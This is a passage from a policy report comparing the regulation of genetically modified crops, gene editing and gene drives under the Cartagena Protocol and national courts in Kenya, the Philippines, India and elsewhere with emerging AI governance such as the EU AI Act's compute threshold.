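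| Supplier | Forecast exports to all buyers (million tonnes) | Main obstacle for Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2.5 | Mostly GM, so the ban applies |
| Tanzania | 0.7 | Export permits |
| Zambia | 0.6 | May hold back grain as a reserve |
| Uganda | 0.3 | Poor weather in the east |
| United States, Brazil and Argentina | 166 | Mostly GM yellow maize, with a 50% tariff |

Kenyans eat white maize, and the large exporters in the Americas mostly sell yellow. Lifting the ban would help Kenya's livestock farmers buy maize from the Americas only if the government also cut the tariff. South Africa has white maize to sell, but about 80% of its crop is GM, according to Freight News' *Lifting ban on GM maize imports prudent for Kenya*.

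The three African suppliers of non-GM maize should export about 1.6 million tonnes. Kenya would still be 700,000 tonnes short if it bought all of that. Zambia refused GM maize in 2002, and its maize crop is now one of the few that Kenya can legally buy. After an exceptional harvest, Zambia may have a surplus of 1.47 million tonnes, which would just close the gap if it sold everything to Kenya. That is unlikely, because Zambia expects a poorer harvest next year.

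The ban did not cause the shortage, and nobody can yet measure how much it has raised food prices. Maize was already selling for more than 50,000 shillings ($388) a tonne in August. The government announced plans to import a million 90-kilogram bags, or 90,000 tonnes. According to Milling MEA's *Kenya anticipates maize deficit of nearly 486,000 tonnes by late September*, that would cover only about 19% of the deficit expected by the end of September. Judging by the USDA's figures, keeping out the nearest large supplier of white maize is likely to be expensive, and it will most hurt poor families who spend much of their income on maize flour.

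### Many ways to stop, no way to finish

The cabinet imposed the ban in one meeting, but to undo it the government has needed a second cabinet decision, the biosafety authority's approval, an environmental licence and the agreement of several courts. Any one of these can hold up the rest. As in India, each approval also gives opponents something new to challenge.

Interim orders favour the side that wants to delay. A judge who has not yet heard the evidence tries to avoid irreversible harm, and planting a GM crop looks harder to reverse than waiting a few more months. Each order is reasonable if it is short. But judges change posts and petitions start again, so the delay stretches to years without anyone having shown that the crop is dangerous.

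The Kenyan government could have avoided some of this by publishing the Thairu report, consulting the public before the repeal and starting with milled grain. Parliament could also pass a law settling which body decides, though opponents could challenge that law as well. Ministers could have lifted the original ban, which the courts did not create, at any time in its first ten years.

Kenyan judges do sometimes give weight to the harm that delay can cause. In December 2025 the High Court blocked a health agreement with the United States on constitutional grounds. The Court of Appeal lifted the block in October 2026, allAfrica reported, because patients who depended on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The programme can run while the case is undecided. The drought might support a similar argument for maize imports, an argument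 that was harder to make when the judges issued their order in March 2025.

### Could Kenyan courts stall AI?

Kenya's government wants the country to become a regional leader in AI. Its national strategy for 2025–2030, launched in March 2025, concentrates on computing infrastructure, data and research. The strategy also calls for new rules, but it is not a law and does not require developers to apply for permission. The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, which an industry association drafted, came closer because it would have required people working in the field to register with a professional body. Technology workers objected that it would shut out newcomers, and parliament did not pass it.

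Worldcoin is the best-known test of how Kenya handles a new technology from abroad. The project, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans irises to create a digital identity that distinguishes humans from AI. When it launched in July 2023, thousands of Kenyans queued in Nairobi to be scanned and receive cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings, then roughly $50. In May, the data protection commissioner had told the company behind it to stop collecting iris scans. On 2 August, nine days after the launch, the interior minister suspended the project.

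The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates on constitutional rights, also took the case to the High Court. In May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that the company had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and that offering cryptocurrency had undermined their consent. She ordered the company to delete the scans within seven days.

So Kenyan institutions can stop a foreign technology company quickly, but the Worldcoin case differed from the maize case. Worldcoin did not need a biosafety-style permit, so it had reached hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it. The court also reached a decision on the substance in under two years, because the judge could check Worldcoin's conduct against specific duties in the Data Protection Act of 2019. And police could close down the scanning because it depended on staff and machines in public places, which a chatbot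 running on servers in another country does not have.

Government systems are more exposed to legal challenge. In October 2021 the High Court halted the rollout of a national digital identity card because officials had not first assessed its data protection risks. If a ministry bought an AI system to choose who receives welfare payments or to screen patients, opponents could challenge the purchase on the same grounds, add a complaint about public participation and ask for an interim order. The system might then be delayed for years, as the maize has been.

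Private use of general-purpose AI is unlikely to stall in this way unless Kenya adopts a licensing law. Many Kenyans already rely on chatbots for work and study, so an order suspending them would take away something people use, as the block on the health programme threatened to do. GM maize never reached Kenyan shops in quantity, so few people could show a court that blocking it had harmed them.

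## New techniques and the treaty's slowing rule-making

The Protocol covers living organisms with a "novel combination of genetic material" made through modern biotechnology. The negotiators were thinking of crops like Roundup Ready soybeans, which carry a bacterial gene and are shipped across borders in bulk. Genome editing, gene drives and synthetic biology have developed since, and none fits the text well.

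### Genome editing and the definition of a GMO

In 2012 researchers showed that they could direct a bacterial protein, Cas9, to almost any chosen stretch of DNA. A short guide molecule matches about 20 letters of the target, Cas9 cuts there, and the cell repairs the cut, often with a small error that disables the gene. Breeders can then remove the editing tool by ordinary crossing, which leaves a plant whose only change may be a few missing letters.

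A government can read "novel combination" to include that plant, because a laboratory altered the DNA directly, or to exclude it, because the same deletion could have arisen by natural mutation. Argentina, which is not a party to the Protocol, exempted most such plants in 2015. Brazil and India, which are parties, did the same in 2018 and 2022. South Africa, also a party, decided in 2021 to regulate edited plants as GMOs.

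If a Brazilian company sells edited soybean seed to South Africa, Brazil may decide that no notification is needed, while South Africa expects a permit application. Testing the seed at the port would not show whether it had been edited, because a missing stretch of DNA looks the same whether it was lost through editing or mutation.

In 2024 the Protocol's compliance committee recommended that the parties consider these conflicting interpretations. EU members and the large exporters of GM crops disagreed, and the parties merely encouraged governments to submit information about their national laws.

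### Gene drives and the missing shipment

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose 1% of the gene copies in a mosquito population carry a drive that copies itself perfectly and does its carriers no harm, and that the mosquitoes mate at random. A mosquito passes on a copy without the drive only if both of its own copies lack it, so the share of copies without the drive is squared each generation. After nine generations it falls from 0.99 to 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%, which means the drive has spread from 1% of copies to more than 99%. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1%.

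Real gene drives spread less smoothly because mutations can block the copying. But in 2018 a team at Imperial College London introduced a drive that makes females sterile into caged populations of malaria mosquitoes, which collapsed within 7 to 11 generations.

A mosquito with a gene drive clearly meets the treaty's definition of a living modified organism. But the consent procedure is designed for shipments from an exporter to a country that can refuse them. If Ghana approved a release, the insects could reach Burkina Faso without anyone sending them. Article 17 would require Ghana to warn its neighbours if it knew that the mosquitoes might cross the border and do significant harm, but it would not give the neighbours a veto over the release.

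Gene drives also make risk assessment harder. Assessors normally ask for local field data, but a small field trial of a powerful drive could turn into a full release. They are also supposed to consider the environment that will receive the organism, which could be everywhere the species lives.

### Synthetic biology and DNA sent as data

Synthetic biology has no agreed scientific definition. *Synthetic biology*, a 2016 decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity, uses a working definition that begins "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology". The definition is broad enough to cover edited plants, yeast that makes vanilla flavouring and cells that researchers hope to build from chemicals.

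Some of these products are not alive, so the Protocol does not cover them. Others never need to cross a border. A researcher in one country can email a DNA sequence to a colleague in another, who orders the molecule from a local supplier and inserts it into a local microbe. Because no organism is exported, the authority in the second country gets no notification. Assessors following Annex III also compare a modified organism with its unmodified parent, but an organism designed largely from scratch would not have one.

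### From treaties to voluntary guidance

In 2000 the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and his colleagues proposed three measures of how far governments have turned an international arrangement into law. Obligation is whether the rules are binding, precision is how clearly they define what is required, and delegation is how much authority governments give third parties to interpret and apply them. A decline in these measures is called "de-legalization", and the biosafety rules show signs of it on all three.

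| Test | Biosafety rules up to 2010 | Developments since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Two binding treaties, the Protocol and its liability supplement | Voluntary guidance on gene-drive mosquitoes |
| Precision | Fixed deadlines and a list of what a notification must contain | A global biosafety target that repeats the convention's general wording |
| Delegation | A compliance committee and expert groups that advise the parties | A request for information in reply to the committee's question on edited plants; no action on the experts' list of priorities |

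The guidance on mosquitoes came out of a process that began in 2018 to find subjects where existing risk assessment methods fell short. The process identified two candidates, gene drives and GM fish. Fish can swim into another country's waters and breed with wild relatives, but in 2022 the parties left them out and asked for guidance on gene drives with a focus on mosquitoes. Researchers are also working on gene drives for rodents. In Cali in 2024, the parties "welcomed" the finished guidance instead of adopting it and named no further subjects (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Risk assessment and risk management*, 2024).

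The Convention on Biological Diversity's treatment of synthetic biology changed more. In 2014 its parties urged governments to take a precautionary approach and to have risk assessment in place for releases into the environment. According to the Third World Network, many delegates had instructions to seek a complete moratorium but met stiff opposition from Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the UK. IP-Watch (2018) reported that delegates at the 2018 conference in Egypt were slow to agree, particularly over whether the decision should single out gene editing. The draft called for a precautionary approach to gene drives, and the final text asked governments to release them only after case-by-case assessment.

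In 2022 the parties set up a system for scanning new developments, with a panel of experts from several disciplines. The experts picked five priorities, including gene drives, self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, and the combination of synthetic biology with AI. In 2024 the parties "noted" this work but did not mention the priorities, and they ordered an action plan on training and technology transfer. The Third World Network reports that some assessment remained on a smaller scale but that the parties did not explicitly continue the scanning.

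The decline looks steeper when compared with the two treaties than with earlier guidance. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2012 decision *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)* already stipulated that the guidance of that time was "not prescriptive" and imposed no obligations. The version that IISD (2016) announced four years later was also voluntary and had a chapter on GM mosquitoes. There were also earlier setbacks. Trudi Zundel of the ETC Group, which campaigns for tighter control of new technologies, complained that the 2016 conference had lost a standing expert group expected to write guidelines for synthetic biology.

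The mosquito guidance is therefore about as binding as anything else the parties had written on risk assessment since the Protocol. The loss of the scanning system is better evidence of retreat, because without it the parties may not notice the next technique their rules don't cover.

### What the parties did in Yerevan

Governments went to the October 2026 conference in Yerevan with little agreement on synthetic biology. The draft from the scientific advisers of the Convention on Biological Diversity left open whether the parties would adopt the action plan or merely take note of it, whether to call it "voluntary", and whether to mention the need for scanning. The advisers had run out of time at their meeting in Nairobi that summer, according to the Third World Network.

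This was the plan ordered in 2024. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) explains that it is meant to build capacity, share knowledge and give countries access to the technology. However the parties worded their decision, a plan of this kind puts no new limit on what anyone may release.

On risk assessment, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Non-paper on item 7* (2025), a draft written a year before the conference, invited governments to report their experience with simplified approval procedures and with using one country's data in another. The parties would consider the replies at their thirteenth meeting, in 2028.

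At the close of the conference, the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity announced that delegates had adopted decisions on both subjects. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) reports that eight decisions under the Protocol were adopted on a single day, 23 October. Delegates may have strengthened the wording in the final negotiations, but neither draft contained a binding rule, and the main disputes were about other subjects. Carbon Brief's summary of the outcomes, a 47-minute read, has sections on finance, subsidies and genetic data but none on biosafety or synthetic biology.

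### Producers with less interest in strict rules

The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that more governments now have biotechnology to sell. In the 1990s most developing countries had almost no biotechnology industry, so strict rules protected them at little cost. Brazil now has a large GM crop industry and prefers that the convention not address the subject. A Chinese state company bought the Swiss seed and pesticide firm Syngenta in 2017, and China began licensing GM maize and soybean seed for its own farmers in 2023. The African Union now sees genome editing largely as a way to raise harvests.

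India fits less well. It has a large pharmaceutical industry and its own gene-edited rice, but it still allows only one GM crop. Interests also change in both directions. In 2019, Burkina Faso let a research project release GM mosquitoes without a gene drive, as a step toward using gene drives against malaria. It shut the project down in 2025.

Most environmental groups now focus on climate change, and only a handful still press the convention for strict rules on biotechnology. The 2022 global plan for nature has 23 targets and contains no mention of precaution. Governments removed a reference to synthetic biology from the plan after repeated objections.

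Seed companies give a different reason, that thirty years of growing GM crops have answered many of the early fears. They have followed the talks closely, and BASF staff wrote the review *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025). The companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but the US National Academies' 2016 review of more than 900 publications gives it some support. The review found no good evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than other foods. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had caused environmental problems, although herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious nuisance for farmers.

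That safety record is a good reason to relax the rules for an edited tomato, but it has hardly any bearing on gene drives or self-spreading vaccines, because nobody has decades of experience with them. The parties cut back their work on both familiar crops and unfamiliar organisms. If experience were the main cause, we would expect them to have loosened the rules for the crops and moved their effort to the unfamiliar organisms. Some of the work may have gone elsewhere, since the World Health Organization has its own guidance on GM mosquitoes and the UN's food agency works on GM fish. Even so, the growth of biotechnology industries explains more of the change than the safety record does.

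### Europe changes its mind on edited plants

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same law as other GMOs. The European Commission proposed to change that in 2023. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a new law in December 2025.

The law creates two categories of edited plants. Plants that breeders could also have produced by conventional means are exempt from most of the GMO rules once an authority confirms that they qualify. Their seed must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Other edited plants stay under the old system of risk assessment and approval. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide do not qualify for the first category, however small the edit.

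There is some support here for both explanations for softer rules. European plant breeders had lobbied for years and warned that they were falling behind competitors abroad. But excluding herbicide-tolerant plants from the softer rules fits the experience with GM crops fairly closely, since resistant weeds were the best-documented problem. A law driven only by commercial interests would probably have eased the rules for those plants too.

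The Commission's proposal separated the categories partly by a limit of 20 genetic changes per plant. France's food safety agency objected that the criteria lacked a sound scientific basis, but the EU's own agency defended them. Under the limit, a plant with 21 harmless changes would face full assessment, while a plant with one important change might not. Numerical limits are easy to apply, but the exact cutoff is hard to justify. The EU has relied on one for AI too.

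### Does a compute threshold age in the same way?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Legislators chose this measure because developers can estimate it before training ends, and because in 2023 it was a tolerable guide to which models were the most capable.

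The computing threshold has become a worse guide to a model's ability. Training above it was rare in 2023, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models over the threshold, many of them no longer close to the best. Better methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding.

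Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The estimate is uncertain, but at that rate a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ in 2026.

So the threshold goes out of date much as the definition of a GMO does, but faster. The Protocol's definition covers a soybean that farmers have grown for thirty years but may not cover an edited plant with a new trait. The threshold is easier to correct, though, because the Commission can change it on its own unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not one.

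Changing the Protocol's definition would require a formal amendment, which takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, about 115 countries, ratify it. The risk assessment rules in Annex III are easier to change, because an amendment to an annex binds every party that does not opt out within a year. The parties could have amended Annex III to cover gene drives but chose voluntary guidance, so the amendment procedure did not prevent them from adopting binding rules.

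An AI treaty that set a compute threshold in its main text would have both problems. The Protocol took 44 months to enter into force after adoption. If efficiency kept improving at the estimated rate over the same length of time, a model trained with about one forty-fifth of the threshold compute could do what a model at the threshold could do when the treaty was signed. Negotiators would do better to define the covered models by their capabilities and leave the numbers to an annex or a technical body. They would probably still want compute as a first filter, because testing capabilities is harder than counting operations.

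### National AI industries and strict rules

France and Germany were an early test of whether a domestic AI industry makes a government less willing to regulate. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, they and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. France had a promising developer in Mistral, then seven months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Brazil, by contrast, reached a similar position only after years of soybean harvests. The binding rules survived, with the compute threshold as part of the compromise.

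South Korea, which has several large AI developers, passed a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone under it for at least a year. China is a partial exception. It has the second-largest AI industry in the world and requires companies to register public chatbots and control their output. Those rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, which remains as important to the Party as the industry grows. Even so, Chinese regulators dropped some of the harsher demands in their April 2023 draft before issuing the final version that summer.

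The United States has the largest AI industry, and its government intervened in model releases in 2026 while rejecting global governance. Having an AI industry therefore seems to make governments more likely to oppose foreign and international limits than their own.

Most countries will never train a frontier model. Their AI companies will build products on foreign models, so their position will be closer to that of Brazil's soybean farmers than to Monsanto's. They want cheap access to the best models and are likely to oppose rules that delay a release, but they have little reason to oppose strict testing or liability that falls on the foreign developer. As these companies multiply, support for import approval will probably shrink, while support for obligations on the few frontier developers could last longer, at least among governments that don't host one.

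## Did the treaty cause the delays?

Critics of the Protocol say it has kept useful crops from farmers who need them. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth (2025), in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, call it one of the biggest barriers to biotechnology, especially for countries that struggle to feed their people. Among the 55 countries they compared, five of the six non-parties had adopted GM crops by 2019 (83%), compared with 19 of the 49 parties (39%). The comparison leaves out 121 other parties without GM crops, many of which lacked the money, scientists or institutions to try.

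The three researchers accept that these numbers do not prove that the treaty caused the delays, and there is good reason to think that causation runs mostly in the other direction. The five non-parties that grew GM crops were the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Chile, all members of the Miami Group. They had GM crops or seed to export before the treaty existed, which gave them a reason to stay out.

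### The same treaty in seven countries

Comparing countries that all joined is a better test. The years in the second column are when the Protocol took effect for each country.

| Country | Party since | Domestic rules | Main approvals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2004 | 1995, new law in 2005 | Soybean 1998, cotton 2005, maize 2007 | Court blocked soybean in 1998; government legalised it from 2003 |
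| South Africa | 2003 | 1997 | Cotton and maize 1997, soybean 2001 | Court set aside approval of one maize in 2024 |
| Nigeria | 2003 | 2015 | Cotton 2018, cowpea 2019, maize 2024 | None |
| Burkina Faso | 2003 | 2006 | Cotton 2008 | Cotton companies phased it out from 2016 |
| Philippines | 2007 | 2002, replaced in 2016 and 2021 | Maize 2002, Golden Rice 2021, aubergine 2022, cotton 2023 | Court revoked the rice and aubergine permits in 2024 |
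| India | 2003 | 1989 | Cotton 2002, mustard 2022 | Aubergine moratorium 2010; mustard stalled in court |
| Kenya | 2003 | 2009 | Cotton 2019, maize 2022 | Import ban 2012; courts froze its repeal |

Brazil's longest delay came before it joined the treaty. In 1998 its biosafety commission approved Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, but a consumer group persuaded a federal judge to block the crop pending an environmental impact study. Farmers in the far south planted seed smuggled from Argentina. By 2003 they had grown so much illegal soy that President Lula legalised the sale of the harvest by decree. Brazil joined the treaty in February 2004. In 2005 its Congress made the commission's safety findings binding on other agencies, though a council of 11 ministers can still overrule an approval in the national interest. The health and environment agencies appealed two maize approvals to that council,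 which upheld both approvals in 2008. If membership caused paralysis, Brazil's delay should have started around the time it joined, but that is about when the delay ended.

South Africa approved GM cotton and maize six years before it joined the Protocol, and it kept approving crops afterwards. Nigeria fits the critics' case better. It passed a biosafety law 12 years after joining and approved its first GM crop three years later. But Kenya passed its law six years before Nigeria did and has made less progress with GM crops.

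The case of insect-resistant aubergine is close to a natural experiment, because regulators in three countries that belong to the Protocol reviewed the same genetic modification, known as EE-1. An Indian minister stopped it in 2010, Bangladesh approved it in 2013, and the Philippines issued a permit in 2022 that a court revoked two years later. Since the treaty and the inserted gene were the same in all three countries, neither can explain why the outcomes differed.

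### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The treaty's text | Delays begin after a country joins, fall mainly on imported seed and are rare outside the treaty |
| Donor influence | Countries that depend most on European aid are the strictest |
| European export markets | Governments block crops that could cost them European customers and allow the rest |
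| Domestic politics and courts | A crop's fate depends on who can challenge its permit and who will defend it |
| Seed companies' choices | Many countries have no GM crops because nobody applied to sell any |

The evidence counts against all three predictions of the theory that the treaty's text caused the delays. Europe stopped approving GM crops in 1998, while diplomats were still negotiating the draft. Domestic institutes developed the Indian mustard and the Philippine crops for release at home, so the consent procedure for imported seed did not hold them up. Countries outside the treaty have had long delays too. Several Australian states banned GM canola for years after the national regulator had licensed it, and the US Food and Drug Administration took about two decades to approve a fast-growing salmon.

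The Protocol may still have strengthened the opponents of GM crops. Trade concerns drove policy in Mexico, China and South Africa, but Gupta and Falkner also found that the Protocol had made precautionary arguments more legitimate there, which helped the people making them, and that more groups now took part in the debates. The three countries' policies did not become more alike. South Africa planted GM maize widely, for example, while Mexico kept it out of its fields. Each country borrowed from both the American and the European approach, and the dispute between the United States and Europe gave them more room to choose.

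A Philippine case shows how that extra legitimacy can work in court. In December 2015 the Supreme Court permanently banned field trials of the aubergine and struck down the country's 2002 rules on GM crops. In a later Court of Appeals decision, Justice Ong (2024) explains that the old rules did not follow the national biosafety framework, a 2006 executive order that requires public participation in line with the Protocol. The treaty therefore helped, through a domestic order, to overturn the rules. The effect was brief, because the government issued new rules within months and the Supreme Court set aside its own decision in July 2016 on the grounds that the trials had already finished.

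The pattern of delays shows little sign of donor influence. Paarlberg's argument that Europe steered African governments away from GM crops does not explain the delays in India, which depends little on aid. Burkina Faso, despite its close ties to France, grew GM cotton years before Nigeria did.

Trade explains some refusals well. *Unplanned Exposure to Genetically Modified Organisms* (Clapp 2006) compared how developing countries reacted when GMOs arrived without warning, and found that trade was a principal driver of their reactions. In Africa, where concerns about exports and the environment both favored refusal, governments refused GM imports quickly. Trade explains the long delays less well, because Kenya and the Philippines import the grains they have been arguing about, and India has no large European market for aubergines to lose.

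Seed companies' choices probably account for most of the 121 countries missing from Ludlow and colleagues' count. Some countries with completed biosafety frameworks never received an application. But a company may skip a country because it expects a slow regulator, so this explanation overlaps with the critics'. Ludlow and colleagues report that the EU's share of the world's investment in agricultural research fell from a third in 1995 to under 8% in 2014, and they blame precautionary rules. They add that slow approvals hurt public laboratories and small firms most. None of this explains India, Kenya or the Philippines, where developers kept applying.

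That leaves domestic politics and courts, which fit the delayed cases best.

### Golden Rice in the Philippines

White rice contains almost no beta-carotene, the pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. Golden Rice has added genes that produce beta-carotene in the part of the grain people eat. Severe vitamin A deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, developed the local version with the International Rice Research Institute.

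PhilRice applied for field trials in February 2017. That April, Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, objected and asked for a formal hearing. A government anti-poverty commission later passed on complaints about poor consultation and the lack of independent risk assessment. The regulator approved the trials in May 2019 and commercial growing in July 2021. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had also cleared the rice, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*.

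In October 2022 the opponents asked the Supreme Court for a writ of *kalikasan* (Filipino for "nature"). The court created this remedy in 2010 for environmental threats that span several cities or provinces, and campaign groups can seek it on the public's behalf. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence.

On 17 April 2024 the appeals court revoked the permits for Golden Rice and the aubergine. It based its decision on a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects, according to the Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*. The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* adds that the judges cited the constitutional right to health. A second ruling in August changed some of the orders but kept the ban on both crops.

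The phrase about certainty comes from the Rio Declaration, but neither the Declaration nor the Protocol requires a product to wait for certainty, a test no new crop could pass. Philippine procedure is stricter. Under the Supreme Court's 2010 rules for environmental cases, judges must apply the precautionary principle when certainty is lacking and give the right to a healthy environment "the benefit of the doubt". The rule that did most to stop Golden Rice was therefore domestic.

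PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban was still in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), which draws on a US Department of Agriculture report. Government projects to distribute the two crops had also stopped.

The regulator has kept approving other crops. In April 2026 it cleared HIZ039, another rice developed by PhilRice and its international partner, this one with extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports the network's arguments that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that corporate-owned seed will push out traditional varieties. The poverty argument is serious, but it doesn't show that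 the rice is unsafe. The argument about corporations is weak because public institutes developed the crop.

Supporters of the technology have concluded that judges are the obstacle. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that each stage of official evaluation takes 35 to 40 working days. It also describes a two-day event this autumn at which ISAAA and an industry association, CropLife Philippines, gave members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court, talks on biotechnology and a tour of a seed plant. Judges need to understand the science, but one side's lobby is a poor source for it, especially when an appeal over GM crops was recently before their court. Learning it this way may also make opponents trust a future ruling less.

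### What did waiting cost?

The best-known estimate for Golden Rice concerns India. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that the perceived costs of approval must have been at least $199 million a year to justify the government's decision to keep waiting. They estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade.

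The estimate assumes that India could have had a useful product from the early 2000s. The first Golden Rice, announced in 2000, contained only about 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram. A version with up to 37 micrograms followed in 2005, and breeders then had to move the trait into varieties farmers would want to plant. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because it was not ready, citing disappointing yields in trials. If they are right, regulators and campaigners are not responsible for most of the lost years. Other ways of tackling the deficiency also reduce what the rice could have added. *Quarter Century of Golden Rice* (2025), from the Institute of Agricultural Sciences for Southern Vietnam, reports that the deficiency has become less common in the Philippines and Bangladesh over the past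 two decades, though poor families remain at risk.

This defence is weaker after the 2021 approval, because the Philippines had a registered variety and a plan to distribute it. The court caused the delay since April 2024. Nobody can say how many children that delay has harmed without knowing how many families would have eaten the rice.

Ludlow and colleagues cite a firmer estimate for Australian canola. Biden and colleagues (2018) calculated that the state bans on GM canola cost farmers A$485 million between 2004 and 2014 and led them to apply an extra 6.5 million kilograms of pesticide ingredients. They used Canada's experience to estimate how fast Australian farmers would have adopted the crop. This probably overstates the loss, because Australians took up GM canola much more slowly than Canadians once the bans ended, partly because some buyers pay more for conventional canola. The figure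 isn't evidence against the Protocol, because Australia never joined it and the states imposed the bans out of concern for export markets.

### What precaution may have prevented

Testing before sale has stopped at least one dangerous product. In the 1990s the American seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Tests showed that people with nut allergies react to the protein the gene makes, and Pioneer dropped the project. The tests took far less time than India has spent on mustard, so the episode supports careful assessment but not open-ended delay.

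Countries that waited also avoided some of the problems that early adopters had, such as herbicide-resistant weeds in the Americas and resistant bollworms in India. Burkina Faso, which gave up GM cotton because of its short fibres, might have gained from waiting. Longer commercial trials might have found the problem, although a biosafety review would not normally look for it.

Defenders of precaution also argue that a society may refuse a technology for reasons other than danger. In its statement *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines 'inspiring'*, the campaign group PAN Asia Pacific calls GM crops profit-driven and unnecessary and favors farming based on ecology. Voters can legitimately reject GM crops on those grounds. Ludlow and colleagues object that regulators have no agreed method for weighing social and economic effects, and often no data. Their objection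 is fair when an official presents a political choice as a scientific finding, but it is no reason to keep the choice from elected politicians. A national ban also overrides other people's choices, including those of farmers who want the seed. Labels and separate supply chains accommodate more preferences, though they would have been hard to run in India's vegetable markets.

The safety record is harder to interpret than either side admits. Ludlow and colleagues count 4,485 official risk assessments by the end of 2019, and say that every credible one found GM crops no riskier than other crops. But many of these assessments cover the same few crops and traits, so they are not thousands of independent tests. Regulators had also screened the crops before farmers grew them, so a clean record could mean that the technology is safe, that the screening worked, or both.

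Suppose farmers had grown 100 truly different GM crops for years without a disaster. If each crop had a 3% chance of causing one, the probability of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So this record would make risks much above 3% per crop unlikely, but it could not rule out a 1% risk, because the chance of seeing no disasters would then be 37%.

Americans have eaten GM soy and maize since the 1990s under fairly light rules, and no health disaster has followed, so stricter countries probably prevented little illness by keeping the same products out. The American record is much weaker evidence about ecological harm, because Iowa has neither Mexico's wild relatives of maize nor India's thousands of local aubergine varieties. Mexico and India had more reason to be cautious about planting GM versions of those crops than the American record suggests.

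### Where regulators' decisions hold

*The Status and Impact of Biosafety Regulation in Developing Economies* (McLean, Foley and Pehu, 2012) found that every country growing GM crops had a system for assessing them before release. India, Kenya and the Philippines also have such systems, so something else must explain how they differ from Brazil and South Africa.

The biggest difference seems to be whether enough people already depend on the crop. The Philippines is the clearest example, because the treaty, the courts and the campaigners are the same for every crop. Farmers there have grown GM maize since its approval in 2002 and had 741,000 hectares of it by February 2025, according to Manila Bulletin. The maize survived the 2015 ruling, whereas Golden Rice had hardly any growers when a court stopped it. Brazil's smuggled soybeans and India's illegal cotton likewise created a group of farmers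 that politicians did not want to punish. It also helps that hardly anyone thinks of cotton as food, and Nigeria, Burkina Faso, India and Kenya all started with GM cotton.

The law on who makes the final decision also matters. Brazil settled this in 2005, and a vote of ministers now resolves disputes between its agencies. In India, the minister can refuse a crop that the expert committee has approved. In Kenya, the cabinet, two regulators and several courts have all been involved in decisions.

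The timing of court orders also matters. Indian and Kenyan judges suspended releases before deciding whether they were lawful, and had no deadline for deciding. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal was equally willing to cite precaution when it set aside the approval of a drought-tolerant maize in 2024. But its ruling was a final judgment on one product, and farmers kept planting the others.

These conditions were drawn from the same few countries they are meant to explain, so they need testing elsewhere. Bangladesh already fits them poorly. It had no established growers of GM aubergine to lobby for approval, and campaigners opposed the crop too. But its agriculture minister wanted the crop, and a public institute had the seed ready to hand out.

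## Where AI differs from genetically modified crops

Several writers have compared AI with genetic engineering, and they draw conflicting lessons. The essay closest to this report's subject is *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, in UCLA School of Law's *AI PULSE Papers*. Its abstract describes a technology that could be either GMOs or AI. Mostly American companies developed it with help from public research money, it promises to reduce poverty and extend lives, and science fiction has long treated it as a menace.

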